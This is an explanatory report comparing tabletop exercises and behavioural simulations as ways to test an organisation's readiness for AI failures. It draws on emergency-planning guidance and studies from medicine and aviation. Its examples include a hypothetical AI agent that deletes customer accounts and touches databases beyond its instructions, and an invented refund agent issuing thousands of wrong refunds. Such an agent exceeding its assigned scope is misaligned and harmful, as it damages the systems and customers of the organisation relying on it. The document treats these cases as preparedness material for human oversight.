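# Tabletop exercises and behavioural simulations as tests of an organisation's readiness for AI failures

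## The two kinds of exercise and the AI failures they test for

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants say what they would do as a scenario unfolds. In a behavioural simulation, participants carry out their response to a staged event while observers record what they do and when. Emergency planners, hospitals and airlines use such exercises to learn how people would cope with events too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Organisations that depend on AI systems have the same difficulty with AI failures, meaning harmful or unintended behaviour of an AI system in use. Examples include confident wrong output, unauthorised actions by an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other software) and sudden loss of the service. Most of the measured evidence on exercises comes from medicine, aviation and emergency planning, and how much of it applies to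 AI is debatable.

### Seven types of exercise

A common starting point is the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the doctrine of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). It sorts seven types of exercise into two groups.

| Type | Group | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Discussion-based | Presenters explain a plan, policy or idea, and participants mostly listen |
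| Workshop | Discussion-based | Participants produce something together, such as a written procedure |
| Tabletop | Discussion-based | Participants talk through their response to a scenario |
| Game | Discussion-based | Players, often in competing teams, make decisions under set rules and see the consequences |
| Drill | Operations-based | Staff perform a single function, and observers compare the result with a standard |
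| Functional exercise | Operations-based | Managers and their staff run the response in real time, though people and equipment usually move only on paper |
| Full-scale exercise | Operations-based | Several organisations respond in real time and send real people and equipment |

FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* distinguishes operations-based exercises by their "actual reaction" to the scenario, such as starting communications or mobilising staff. Behavioural simulations are operations-based and include functional exercises, full-scale exercises and drills triggered by a staged event. Functional exercises are the closest fit for AI failures because the response to a chatbot failure consists almost entirely of messages, decisions and changes to access rights, most of which staff can carry out for real at their desks. In a flood exercise, by contrast, the organisers may have to pretend that boats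 and pumps have moved.

Games are hard to classify because players make decisions, sometimes fast and under stress, but act on a model of the organisation rather than through its own tools. The "stress test" in the UK Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) is close to a game. A red group of players introduces trouble, a blue group responds, and the red group then attacks the response. This is much more demanding than an ordinary tabletop, but it is still a discussion.

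Guidance bodies use different names for the same kinds of exercise, which causes confusion. *Crisis Exercises* (Rouse, 2023) compares the terms used by five of them. The British Standards Institution and the UK's Emergency Planning College use "simulation" for what FEMA calls a functional exercise, and "live play" or "live" exercise for what FEMA calls a full-scale exercise. The World Health Organization uses "simulation" more broadly and counts a tabletop as a type of simulation exercise (WHO, 2017). A company that reports having "simulated an AI incident" may therefore have held an hour's conversation, and the only way to know is to ask what the participants did.

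### A tabletop, step by step

One example for AI is the Australian National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), a facilitator's guide to three short tabletop exercises. In the first, a business's customer-facing chatbot, Sam, saves time but then starts giving out misleading information.

Two weeks ahead, the facilitator chooses the scenario, books a room and sends round some reading on good AI practice. Three to five people take part, including the facilitator, and the others first see the scenario on the day. The briefing takes ten minutes and a first discussion another ten. For the next half hour the facilitator reads out injects, which are pieces of new information introduced during the exercise, and the group discusses each one. In Sam's case an inject might be an angry complaint or the threat of a lawsuit. The group spends the last ten minutes choosing up to three governance problems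 and one to three actions for the coming months. An hour is short for a tabletop exercise, whereas Yale New Haven Health's *Exercise Types* gives four to eight hours.

Much depends on the facilitator. FEMA asks for an experienced one, while the National AI Centre thinks anyone in the organisation can do it, regardless of seniority or technical knowledge. The Centre's most useful advice is to question vague answers. If a participant says "We would check the policy", the facilitator should ask which policy, who owns it and where the organisation keeps it. Those questions can reveal that an answer lacks substance, but they cannot establish whether the participant would find the policy with a customer waiting on the phone.

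FEMA also distinguishes basic tabletops, in which the scenario stays fixed, from advanced ones, in which new messages change it and the players' decisions affect what comes next. The Australian exercises fall between the two. New messages arrive during the exercise, but the facilitator is instructed to use them as written, so the players' decisions don't affect later messages.

After the exercise, the participants usually hold what FEMA calls a hotwash, an immediate discussion of what went well and badly. The organisers then write an after-action report, a record of what an exercise or incident showed and what the organisation should correct. Under HSEEP, the report comes with an improvement plan, which lists the corrective actions and lets managers track them. The National AI Centre asks only for a short summary of decisions, risks and agreed actions.

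### A behavioural simulation, step by step

Suppose the same business simulated Sam's failure instead of gathering people in a room. At ten on a weekday morning, a controller, one of the people running the exercise, poses as a customer and writes to the ordinary complaints address, saying that Sam promised a refund the company now refuses to pay. A second complaint comes by phone twenty minutes later. The staff on shift have their usual screens and access rights, and the manager who approved Sam is on leave.

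This simulation is constrained because it keeps the limits of real work, such as a running clock, partial information, actual access rights and absent colleagues. It is also in situ because it takes place in the real workplace, with the usual staff and equipment. If the organisers do not tell participants in advance when it will happen, it is also a no-notice exercise. A simulation can lack any of these features. Staff might work in a copy of the complaints system, in a training room, on a date that everyone knows.

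Controllers follow a script, which FEMA calls a master scenario events list. Each entry gives a time, a message, its recipient and the response the planners expect, with space to note what happened. From a separate room, called the simulation cell, controllers play everyone who is not taking part, such as the supplier's help desk. If staff act sooner than expected, the evaluators note the time and let play continue. If staff don't take an expected action, a controller can send a "contingency inject" to prompt them. This keeps the exercise going, but from then on the observers are recording what staff do after a hint.

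In Sam's case the observers would want to know when somebody opened the first complaint, when somebody first suspected the chatbot rather than the customer, and when somebody tried to switch it off. They might find hesitation, which is the delay between the information needed to act becoming available and the first action that responds to it. A handoff is the transfer of information, a task or authority from one person, team or organisation to another. Here the service desk has to pass the complaint to whoever runs the chatbot, who may have to pass it to the supplier. The observers might also find a latent safety threat, which is a flaw in equipment, procedure, staffing or teamwork that does no harm until an emergency exposes it, such as an off switch that works only from the absent manager's account.

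These observations are useful only if the exercise has enough fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the features of the real situation that affect behaviour. It doesn't have to be realistic in every detail. The Cabinet Office similarly says that the scenario must be sensible enough that participants don't dispute it, and that beyond this, what matters is whether it tests the right decisions and behaviours. For Sam, an ordinary complaint in the usual inbox probably adds more fidelity than a mocked-up television report.

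Unlike a discussion, live play also risks misleading people outside the exercise, who may think a message is real. According to the Cabinet Office, most organisers therefore mark their injects prominently with the word "exercise". This is awkward for a no-notice simulation, because recipients who see the label will know the complaint is false. Organisers who omit the label need another way to keep the message from reaching outsiders, and a controller with the authority to stop play.

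The debriefing comes last. Participants give their account, and the controllers and evaluators meet separately to compare notes. Evaluators need to talk to participants to learn the reasons for the behaviour recorded in the log. For example, a member of staff who waited eleven minutes before calling anyone may have been looking for the number.

All this takes more resources than a tabletop exercise. In FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises*, planning and training time rises from the seminar at one end to the full-scale exercise at the other. The Cabinet Office says that many organisations mainly use tabletops, which help them get around the barriers of cost, complexity and lead time.

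### Three AI failures

Wrong output that looks normal is the hardest failure to notice. The National AI Centre's scenarios are all more or less of this kind. Besides Sam, they include a recruitment tool that may be screening out applicants unfairly and a grant application, drafted with generative AI, that contains inaccurate citations. The text reads well and the rankings arrive in the usual format, so the error has to be noticed by someone who knows the subject or is harmed by the result, perhaps a customer, a rejected applicant or a reviewer who looks up a reference. The manager responsible for the service normally has the authority to stop the system, but may never have had to use it. The organisation needs to tell everyone who relied on the wrong output, which it can do only if it kept a record of who received it. It also needs to tell the supplier and, in some countries and sectors,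 a regulator.

An agent acting beyond its instructions does damage more directly. Suppose a company sets an agent to tidy its customer records and the agent deletes accounts it has classed as duplicates. The first person to notice may be whoever reads the activity logs, if anyone does, or the owner of a database the agent should not have touched. To stop the agent, somebody has to revoke its credentials. That person often works in IT or security, and the team that gave the agent its task may not know whom to call. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out how control actions in general can go wrong, and the same categories apply to a shutdown: it may not happen, may happen when it does harm, may happen too late or may last for the wrong length of time. The company must also tell the owners of every system the agent reached, including any outside the company,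 because they will have to look for damage themselves.

When staff lose a service they have come to rely on, they notice easily because screens freeze and people complain. There is nothing left to stop, so the question of authority is who may order a return to manual working, and when. Everyone is tempted to wait if the service might be back in ten minutes. Customers and the colleagues who depend on the finished work need to be told of the delay. The less obvious difficulty is the manual procedure itself. Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, which is how a task is done according to managers and plans, from work as done, which is how staff actually do it. If an AI tool has sorted insurance claims for two years, the plan may still call for staff to sort them by hand, even though nobody on shift has ever done it.

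Unlike a fire, an AI failure may set off no alarm, because a system that returns wrong answers can appear to technical monitors to be running normally. Harm can also spread faster than it would from human error. A chatbot that misstates the refund policy can mislead all customers in the same hour, whereas a clerk would mislead them one at a time. The supplier's engineers may be the only people able to reverse an update or restore the service. This dependence on suppliers predates today's AI systems, as does the UK Government's *Business Continuity Management*, guidance for local emergency responders that describes joint exercises with critical contractors as useful.

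None of these features is unique to AI, and not every AI failure has them. An outage, for example, is obvious. A computer intrusion can be just as silent and fast as an AI failure, so an organisation that has rehearsed for cyberattacks is probably better prepared. But when a failure gives no warning, the way an exercise begins matters. If the facilitator opens by announcing that the chatbot is wrong, the participants don't have to notice the error themselves, which may be the hardest part of the response.

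### Three purposes that organisers confuse

Organisers hold exercises to train people, test a plan or measure readiness, and often claim that a single event does all three. The UK Government guidance lists validation, training and testing as the main purposes. But its "validation" and "testing" both concern existing arrangements, and neither quite measures how the organisation would perform on an ordinary day.

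Training succeeds if the participants are better at the end than at the start, so hints, pauses and second attempts all help. A test of a plan checks whether the written steps work when capable people follow them. Rouse insists that only competent people can test arrangements, because if untrained staff fail, nobody can tell whether the fault lay with them or with the plan. Measuring readiness means finding out what the organisation would do if the failure happened this afternoon, with whoever is on shift and whatever plan they remember. The result should reflect any lack of training among those staff, and hints or a fortnight's warning would distort it.

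Rouse goes further and argues that one exercise cannot serve several needs, however large its budget, and that a series of smaller ones is better. He works for an oil spill response company that sells exercises, so he has a financial interest in this advice. It also seems a little too strict, since people normally learn something from an exercise that measures their performance. Still, teaching and measurement conflict when a controller sees a member of staff stuck and must decide whether to help. The organisers should decide beforehand which purpose takes priority.

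The same confusion affects how people read the results. The National AI Centre offers its tabletops as a way to test how an organisation would respond in practice, but also tells facilitators to make clear that the session is for learning, not assessment. The no-blame rule makes it easier for people to admit gaps, which is what a first discussion needs. But because participants have no standard to meet, a good session is weak evidence that the organisation is ready. The Cabinet Office regards an exercise that demonstrates a perfect plan as a wasted opportunity. That is sound advice when the aim is to find flaws, but discarding faultless runs would bias a measurement of readiness.

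The purpose of an exercise also affects which kind to run first. According to WHO, the tabletop is the only one of its exercise types that does not require an existing response plan. A business that has never decided who may switch Sam off can decide this in an hour's discussion, and it will learn more from a staged failure once it has an answer to test.

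## Why a discussion and a simulation can give different answers

To respond to an AI failure, somebody has to notice a sign of trouble, recognise what it means, decide what to do, hand the problem to whoever can deal with it, act, and confirm that the action worked. In practice, people sometimes repeat steps or take them out of order. A typical tabletop makes nearly all of these steps easier than they would be in a real incident.

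| Step | At work | In a typical tabletop |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Somebody spots the sign among ordinary messages | The facilitator reads it out |
| Recognise | Somebody connects the sign with the AI system | Everyone knows that the exercise is about an AI failure |
| Decide | Someone with authority chooses on partial information | The group talks it over |
| Hand off | Staff find the right person and explain the problem | That person is in the room and has heard everything |
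| Act | Somebody uses a login, a phone number or a skill | A participant says what they would do |
| Confirm | Somebody checks that the harm has ended | The facilitator moves on to the next inject |

A tabletop tests the deciding step best. A good facilitator can make the other steps harder, for instance by starting with one ambiguous complaint, forbidding an "absent" manager to speak or asking a participant to produce the phone number. But a tabletop can't show whether participants would notice a problem in the middle of other work, because they have no other work to do.

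The last two steps matter especially for AI. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight of an AI system as monitoring it and intervening when necessary. They argue that intervening requires both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it. They warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so. In a tabletop exercise, a manager can sincerely accept that responsibility without anyone finding out whether the off switch works.

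### An invented example: 40 wrong refunds a minute

The following case and its numbers are invented. A retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. After an update, the agent starts approving 40 refunds a minute for goods that nobody has returned.

The retailer first holds a tabletop exercise. The facilitator announces the fault to the head of customer service, the IT manager and the supplier's representative, who agree that they would stop the agent in 15 minutes. By then it would have issued 600 wrong refunds.

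Some weeks later the retailer simulates the same fault one evening, in a copy of its refund system.

| Stage | Minutes | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising that the agent is at fault | 22 | 880 |
| Finding someone with authority to stop it | 14 | 560 |
| Getting the supplier to act | 9 | 360 |
| Confirming the stop | 6 | 240 |
| Total | 51 | 2,040 |

In the final stage, the supplier disables the agent but overlooks its queue, so refunds already queued keep going out at the same rate until somebody checks the payment system and clears the queue.

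The tabletop team correctly estimated that getting the supplier to act and confirming the stop would take 15 minutes in total. But they left out the 36 minutes that passed before anyone on shift knew both what was wrong and who could stop it. The tabletop participants knew about the fault from the beginning, so it would be fairer to time the response from when staff recognised the fault, but it would still have taken 29 minutes.

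Steps can also fail outright. Suppose somebody has noticed the problem and each of the five remaining steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If noticing is also 90% reliable, the figure falls to 53%. For the five steps together to succeed 90% of the time, each would have to succeed about 98% of the time. So participants who discuss a plan one step at a time can correctly judge each step likely to work and still be far too confident that the whole plan will work.

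The steps probably don't fail independently, since a short-staffed evening could cause several to fail at once. All five steps would succeed 90% of the time if failures always happened together, but only 50% of the time if they never did. Staff can also retry a failed step, in which case the failure delays the response by minutes rather than ending it.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Part of the gap comes from people's beliefs about how work is done. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Hollnagel (2017) traces the distinction between work as imagined and work as done to French ergonomics in the 1950s. He separates people's ideas about their own work from their ideas about other people's. People who misjudge their own work find out quickly and adjust, but those who write procedures for others usually do so elsewhere, at another time and with partly outdated information, and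 may never learn that the procedures don't work.

Hollnagel adds that every plan also assumes certain working conditions, which he calls the "World-as-Imagined". The retailer's plan might read "the customer service manager instructs the supplier to suspend the agent". This assumes that the manager is at work, and that the supplier answers its phone in the evening and will take instructions from this manager. Participants in a tabletop exercise may not mention any of these assumptions, because the manager and the supplier are sitting next to each other.

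If Hollnagel is right, who takes part in a tabletop matters a great deal. Department heads mostly describe other people's work, while the staff who answer complaints in the evening describe their own, so including those staff should bring the discussion closer to what would happen. Even they will leave things out, as will teams that brainstorm possible failures, because some obstacles are too ordinary to come to mind.

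*Let us to the TWISST; Plan, Simulate, Study and Act* (Colman and Hebbar, 2023) gives examples from a children's emergency department in Atlanta. Staff there responded to the same simulated emergency three times in a real trauma room, which revealed 41 latent safety threats. Nurses switched roles partway through and kept crossing the room. The doctor in charge had a poor view of the monitor and missed changes in the patient's condition. The board that goes under a patient for chest compressions was on the wrong side of the bed, whereas in a discussion someone would have just said that they would fetch the board.

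But the simulation also relied on discussion. Staff identified the threats in the 35-minute debriefing after each 20-minute scenario, when facilitators asked about workarounds and obstacles. They had an advantage over people in a tabletop because they had just experienced the events they were discussing.

The gap between what staff say and what they do doesn't always reflect badly on them. Hollnagel objects to treating every departure from a plan as a fault, since staff may depart from a plan because it is a bad one. Bochatay, Muller-Juge and colleagues (2017), in *Are role perceptions of residents and nurses translated into action?*, found differences in both directions. They interviewed 14 junior doctors and 14 nurses at a Swiss hospital about their roles, then watched the same people manage two simulated cases two weeks later. Across 13 parts of the job, such as planning or giving feedback,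 agreement between what people had mentioned and what they did was modest, with a kappa coefficient of 0.25 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

Participants often mentioned giving feedback but did little of it. Few nurses mentioned sharing goals with the doctors, but all the nurses acted as if they shared them. One nurse explained afterwards that people concentrate on what they think the job is and ignore the rest. The kappa probably overstates the problem, because not mentioning a task in an interview isn't the same as saying you wouldn't do it. Still, a tabletop can miss strengths as well as weaknesses, and an organisation that rewrites its procedures afterwards may remove something useful that nobody mentioned.

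### Intentions and behaviour

A person can also know exactly what the work requires, sincerely intend to do it and then not do it. The main evidence that intentions have only a limited effect is Webb and Sheeran's (2006) meta-analysis, *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, which statistically pooled the results of 47 experiments. In each experiment, researchers had successfully strengthened one group's intention to do something and then compared its behaviour with a control group's.

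The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Intentions changed by *d* = 0.66 and behaviour by only *d* = 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated group had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group but scored higher on behaviour than only about 64%. A persuasive exercise can therefore change people's intentions much more than their behaviour. The figures don't measure what share of promises people keep, so they don't justify cutting a tabletop's estimates by half.

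Organisers of a tabletop exercise have only self-reports to work with, and studies have found that intentions predict self-reported behaviour better than measured behaviour. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) cites a review in which intentions, together with people's sense of control over the behaviour, explained 31% of the variation in self-reported behaviour but only 20% when researchers measured behaviour objectively. *Do self-reported intentions predict clinicians' behaviour* (Eccles, Hrisos and colleagues, 2006) covers ten studies of health professionals. In one of them, nurses' intentions to clean their hands correlated at 0.39 with how often they said they did it, but at only 0.09 with how often observers saw them do it. That study included only 120 nurses, and the second correlation was too small to distinguish from zero.

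Much of this research concerns habits such as exercise, where people have weeks to lose interest. An employee who sees a runaway agent has a much stronger reason to act, so the gap may be smaller. But several of the causes listed in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) apply to emergencies at least as well as to exercise. People miss brief opportunities to act and fail to make the necessary preparations, such as asking for access rights. They also underestimate how long tasks will take, and they plan while calm, overlooking how they will feel when they have to act.

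### Attention, time pressure and rank

People can forget an intention almost at once. In an experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided. An employee who means to report a strange refund as soon as the current call ends is in a similar position. Experiments with pilots in flight simulators suggest that surprise makes things worse.

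Discussion also gives people time to think. *Silence That Can Be Dangerous* studied whether health workers would speak up in written scenarios. It lists as a limitation that respondents could weigh the risks and benefits at leisure, without the time pressure and social relationships that are known to keep people quiet at work.

People discussing a scenario can easily underestimate how much rank would influence them. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling had a stranger telephone 22 hospital nurses, claim to be a doctor and order twice the maximum labelled dose of an unfamiliar drug. All but one set out to give it before an observer stopped them. Of 33 other nurses and nursing students who only read a description of the situation, 31 said they would refuse. But when Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a familiar drug and let the nurses consult each other, only 2 of 18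 were prepared to give the overdose. A simulation can therefore be as misleading as a questionnaire if it changes such details, for instance by including a colleague who would normally have gone home.

Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021), in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, tested the effect of rank directly. One at a time, 59 students of respiratory therapy and paramedicine assisted an actor playing a senior doctor, who repeatedly failed to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin as its oxygen level fell. If a student objected, he replied that he was ultimately responsible for what happened. According to the researchers, every student realised that the patient was in danger, but 21 of them never directly challenged the doctor. On average, those 21 still offered four suggestions or questions and read out the oxygen level five times, more often than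 the students who did challenge him.

A week earlier, about half the students had written about how obedience can cause medical errors and what they would do to prevent one. This is close to what people do in a tabletop, and it made no detectable difference. The experiment had so few students that it could have missed a small benefit, and some of the 21 might have spoken up later, since most runs ended within about two minutes. Even so, an observer with a checklist that said "raises concern" would have ticked it for nearly everyone, although the patient needed someone to say "stop".

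Violato and colleagues added a distressed relative to half the simulation runs, expecting the distraction to make students more obedient. But 17 of 20 respiratory therapy students challenged the doctor with the relative present, compared with only 6 of 20 without her. Perhaps her distress made the danger harder to ignore. Pressure doesn't always make people perform worse, and it would be hard to predict from a discussion which kinds of pressure will.

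### What a discussion can settle

The points so far favour simulation, but some questions don't come up when people are busy responding. *Getting everyone to the table*, a study of tabletop exercises with midwives, obstetricians and nurses, points out that simulation programmes can overlook the policies, pay structures and laws that shape how people work. For the retailer, these questions include whether it may take back a refund that a customer has already spent, whether the contract obliges the supplier to respond in the evening, and who is legally entitled to suspend a service that customers have paid for. Staff at a refund desk can't settle these questions at eight in the evening, and if they try to during a simulation, the results will mostly reflect the time needed to reach a lawyer.

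A tabletop can also cover many versions of the same event. The group can ask what would change if it happened on a Sunday, if the refunds were too small for anyone to complain about, or if stopping the agent also stopped legitimate refunds. A simulation follows one version, and its participants may never face the hard decision if somebody solves the problem early.

Decisions made in a discussion can prevent many of the wrong refunds. Suppose the retailer's managers hold a second tabletop and agree that any shift supervisor may suspend the agent without asking. If this removes the 14 minutes spent looking for someone with authority, it prevents 560 wrong refunds. Suppose they also agree that the supervisor should get an alert after 200 unusual refunds, which takes five minutes at 40 a minute. If the supervisor recognises the problem immediately, the whole response takes 20 minutes and the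 retailer issues 800 wrong refunds instead of 2,040. The managers can choose the rule and the threshold only by discussing them, but they would need another simulation to test whether the alert works and whether the supervisor believes it.

Unclear authority seems to be a common problem. Datta's *From Tabletop to Reality* lists it among the recurring gaps in executive cyber exercises, along with hesitation when information is incomplete. This is only a practitioner's impression, since Datta gives no figures and writes for SANS, a company that sells such exercises.

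Tabletops may narrow the gap between intention and behaviour if they produce plans that tie an action to a specific cue, such as "if the refund alert sounds, I will suspend the agent before I call anyone". Eccles and colleagues mention these "implementation intentions" among the things that help people do what they intend. A group that finishes with a few plans like this has probably gained more than one that has agreed to "escalate promptly".

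### People who know they are being watched

A simulation is also only a substitute for real work. Shorrock (2020), in *Proxies for work-as-done*, argues that practically all attempts to understand work rely on such substitutes. According to *What you see may not be what you get!*, his list of them includes "work-as-simulated". The main problem with simulations is that participants usually know they are in an exercise.

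Staff who expect trouble look for it, so they are likely to notice a planted complaint sooner than a real one. Staff who know that someone is watching may follow a written procedure that they normally ignore. Others may do worse than usual. In *My skills are going to be exposed*, a study of anxiety among medical students in simulations, one student felt out of their depth and another described becoming "a little bit snappy". Mistakes also have less serious consequences in an exercise. People may suspend a copy of a refund agent more readily than the real one, because suspending the real one annoys customers and may need explaining to a director the next morning.

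Violato and colleagues tried to avoid these effects by telling the students that the research was about personality and learning, and by discarding the results of one participant who had guessed that the simulation would be about challenging authority. Few employers could deceive their staff like this more than once. No-notice exercises remove the warning, but staff who have been caught out before may mistake the next real complaint for a drill.

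Participants' own opinions don't settle whether they behaved as they would in a real incident. In *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, a simulation study of speaking up in medical teams, participants' reflections suggested that their responses resembled their earlier experiences, but the researchers decline to make any claim about how closely behaviour in the exercise matched real practice. For the retailer, the likely direction of the error differs by stage. The 22 minutes for recognition is probably an underestimate, because the evening shift knew something was coming. The 14 minutes spent finding someone with authority is more believable, if the manager really was at home and nobody had asked her to keep her phone on.

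## Evaluations of tabletop exercises

Most studies of tabletop exercises measure what participants thought of the exercise or learned from it. Few measure what anyone did afterwards. Researchers often sort such studies using Donald Kirkpatrick's 1959 scheme for evaluating training, which has four levels: reaction, learning, behaviour and results. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, add a level "2+" for performance that evaluators score during the exercise. The table illustrates each level with the retailer whose AI agent issued wrong refunds, and shows how many of the 13 studies in their review reached it. A study can count at several levels.

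| Level | What evaluators measure | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reaction | Whether participants liked the exercise and found it useful | A shift supervisor rates the tabletop 5 out of 5 | 10 |
| 2. Learning | Changes in knowledge, skills or attitudes | She can say who may suspend the agent | 10 |
| 2+. Applied learning | Performance during the exercise, scored against a standard | Her team makes the right decisions in the right order | 8 |
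| 3. Behaviour | What participants do at work afterwards | She suspends the agent when a real alert sounds | 2 |
| 4. Results | Effects on the organisation or the people it serves | The retailer issues fewer wrong refunds | 3 |

The review covers tabletop exercises on mass-casualty emergencies. The studies come from nine countries, and only one was a randomised trial. Only one study retested participants after a delay, which was one week.

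On a strict definition of observed behaviour, the count in the behaviour row would be zero rather than 2, because observers did not watch participants respond to an emergency in either study. One study relies on what staff said about their own response to a terrorist attack. The other reports that participants later took on jobs such as preparedness coordinator for their department.

Evaluations of health training show a similar pattern to those of tabletops. *Applications of the Kirkpatrick Model in Post-secondary Health Sciences Education* covers 34 studies of health training. Thirty of them measured participants' reactions, nearly always with a survey, and 29 measured learning.

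### Satisfaction and knowledge

*Disaster preparedness knowledge and experiences among nurses* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports good outcomes at all four levels, but most of its evidence belongs at the bottom two. Ninety nurses from 30 healthcare institutions in Anhui, China, competed in teams for a day. They had 90 minutes for each of three scenarios: an earthquake, a serious traffic accident and an outbreak of unexplained respiratory disease. Eighty-five returned usable questionnaires.

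The nurses' average score for satisfaction and self-confidence was 4.42 out of 5. Their self-rated knowledge, on a scale from "absent" to "excellent", rose significantly in all six areas tested. The median for triage (sorting patients by urgency) rose from 3.6 to 4.0, while the median for biological preparedness stayed at 3.0. There was no control group. Some of the improvement may have come from reading, because the nurses filled in the first questionnaire a week before the competition, and one told interviewers about systematically studying the recommended books beforehand.

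To measure behaviour, Hu and colleagues used a questionnaire on whether the exercise had encouraged things like collaboration and active learning. The average score was 4.40 out of 5, but this is a rating of the teaching. They acknowledge that it is only an indirect indicator and that they didn't observe anyone at work.

Hu and colleagues measured results by counting what the 30 institutions did about disaster nursing in 2025, including 15 emergency drills and more than 220 public education events. They give no figures for an earlier year and concede that other initiatives may have contributed. The ethics committee approved the study on 31 July 2025, so if the competition took place after that, some of the year's activities probably came before it. Expert judges scored the teams on triage, clinical decisions and teamwork. Those scores would have been much better evidence of performance, but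 the paper's results don't include them.

*Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses* (Cha and Lee, 2023) reports a study of 29 nurses at a Korean hospital that used a knowledge test as well as self-ratings. The nurses' average score rose from 11.4 to 16.7 on 19 questions, and their rating of their own competence rose from 67 to 79 out of 90. But the programme also included online lectures and one-to-one practice with protective clothing, and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the hour-long tabletop contributed.

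Small studies of a single event are common in this field. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, reviewed 15 studies, most of them about tabletops. Ten evaluated a single exercise, and only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. Many of the lessons came from the reflections of the people who had developed the exercise, who are not the best judges of whether it worked. Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, reviewed 29 papers on disaster exercises of all kinds. They list questionnaires among the most common evaluation methods and call for more rigorous methods.

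### Scoring decisions during the exercise

Evaluators learn more if they compare participants' decisions with an outside standard. *Hospital incident command system (HICS) performance in Iran; decision making during disasters* (Djalali, Castren and colleagues, 2012) made this comparison at 23 Iranian hospitals in 2008 and 2009. The hospitals had all adopted the Hospital Incident Command System, an American scheme that gives each manager a defined position in an emergency and a "job action sheet" listing the position's tasks.

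Each hospital held a tabletop of up to two hours on its most likely disaster, which was an earthquake in 15 cases. Participants wrote down their decisions. The same three evaluators then compared them with the job action sheets and gave each position between 0 and 3 points, up to a maximum of 192 for the hospital. The average was 85, or 44% of the maximum. Nineteen hospitals fell in the intermediate band, four in the lowest and none in the highest. No hospital had a disaster plan, and only two had a command centre.

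Public hospitals scored 91 on average and university hospitals 75, a plausible difference given that the public hospitals had adopted the system about a year earlier and had more money for training. Hospitals that had received an advanced course scored 12 points higher than the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

Djalali and colleagues didn't measure how closely the evaluators agreed when scoring separately, and the boundaries between the bands were based on expert opinion. A bigger problem is that a manager who writes "order more oxygen" gets the same score whether or not the supplier would respond. The researchers cite an earlier study linking decisions in tabletops to performance in functional exercises, but say that the link with outcomes still needs studying. I expect a low score to be more informative than a high one, because staff who overlook a task during a calm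 discussion may well overlook it in an earthquake.

Software can record much more. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) describes 25 exercises for 743 trainees, mostly students, on INJECT, an open-source web platform. In the simpler exercises, trainees answer questionnaires and discuss their decisions. In the others, they email simulated colleagues and use mock tools, such as a firewall that blocks traffic from an address they type in. The platform logs each action and its time. The email exercises are partway to a behavioural simulation, since trainees write the messages themselves.

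Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, used such logs to study what predicts success. Their data came from five exercises of about 90 minutes, in which 23 teams with 76 members were each given up to 18 tasks. The researchers classified the teams' emails by the kind of thinking involved, from remembering a fact to creating something new, and compared this with what the task required. They scored the mismatch from 0 to 2, and each extra point was associated with 35% lower odds of completing the task. The thinking levels and the mismatch together explained only about 4% of the variation in success.

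Given one completed and one uncompleted task, a statistical model that used the wording of the emails and the activity logs would rate the completed one as more likely to succeed about 80% of the time. Predictions based on counts of the kinds of thinking in the emails would do so 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

A team's emails and logs contain information about its performance that a satisfaction survey would miss. But they came from the same stretch of work as the tasks, so the model was partly detecting success as it happened. The researchers also gave a team the worst mismatch score if it sent no email, even though some tasks, such as blocking an address, didn't need one. They didn't test whether successful teams did better in a later exercise or a real incident.

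Logs can be misleading in other ways. Vykopal and colleagues found that an exercise can stall if trainees miss an action that its designer thought obvious. When several teams need a reply from an instructor at once, some must wait, and an evaluator looking only at the times could mistake the instructor's delay for the team's hesitation. They also warn of an "illusion of coverage", in which a facilitator follows the software and misses what is happening in the room. Their 24 lessons are based on trainee questionnaires and discussions among eight instructors, even though the platform had recorded what the trainees did.

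### What tabletops bring to light

Tabletops have a better record of finding flaws in an organisation's arrangements. The broadest evidence comes from Dausey, Buehler and Lurie's *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (2007). Between 2003 and 2006, they and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and elsewhere ran 31 tabletops with state and local health departments in 13 US states. The exercises lasted two to eight hours, and about half concerned smallpox. The researchers drew their findings from after-action reports, participants' evaluation forms and their own discussions.

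Nearly all the departments had the same problems, many of which involved unclear roles. Participants often didn't know whether the local department, the state department or the hospital should collect samples for the laboratory, or who should transport them. In a few places the police were surprised to learn that transport was their job.

Contact details were missing as well. Many local departments could reach hospitals but had no reliable way to contact doctors who worked elsewhere.

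Authority was often unclear. Departments struggled to decide when to set up a formal command structure and who should lead it, so many delayed and carried on informally as the imaginary outbreak grew. They also didn't know when to hand control to the state. State officials were surprised by how much help local departments wanted, and most local participants assumed that federal staff would arrive quickly.

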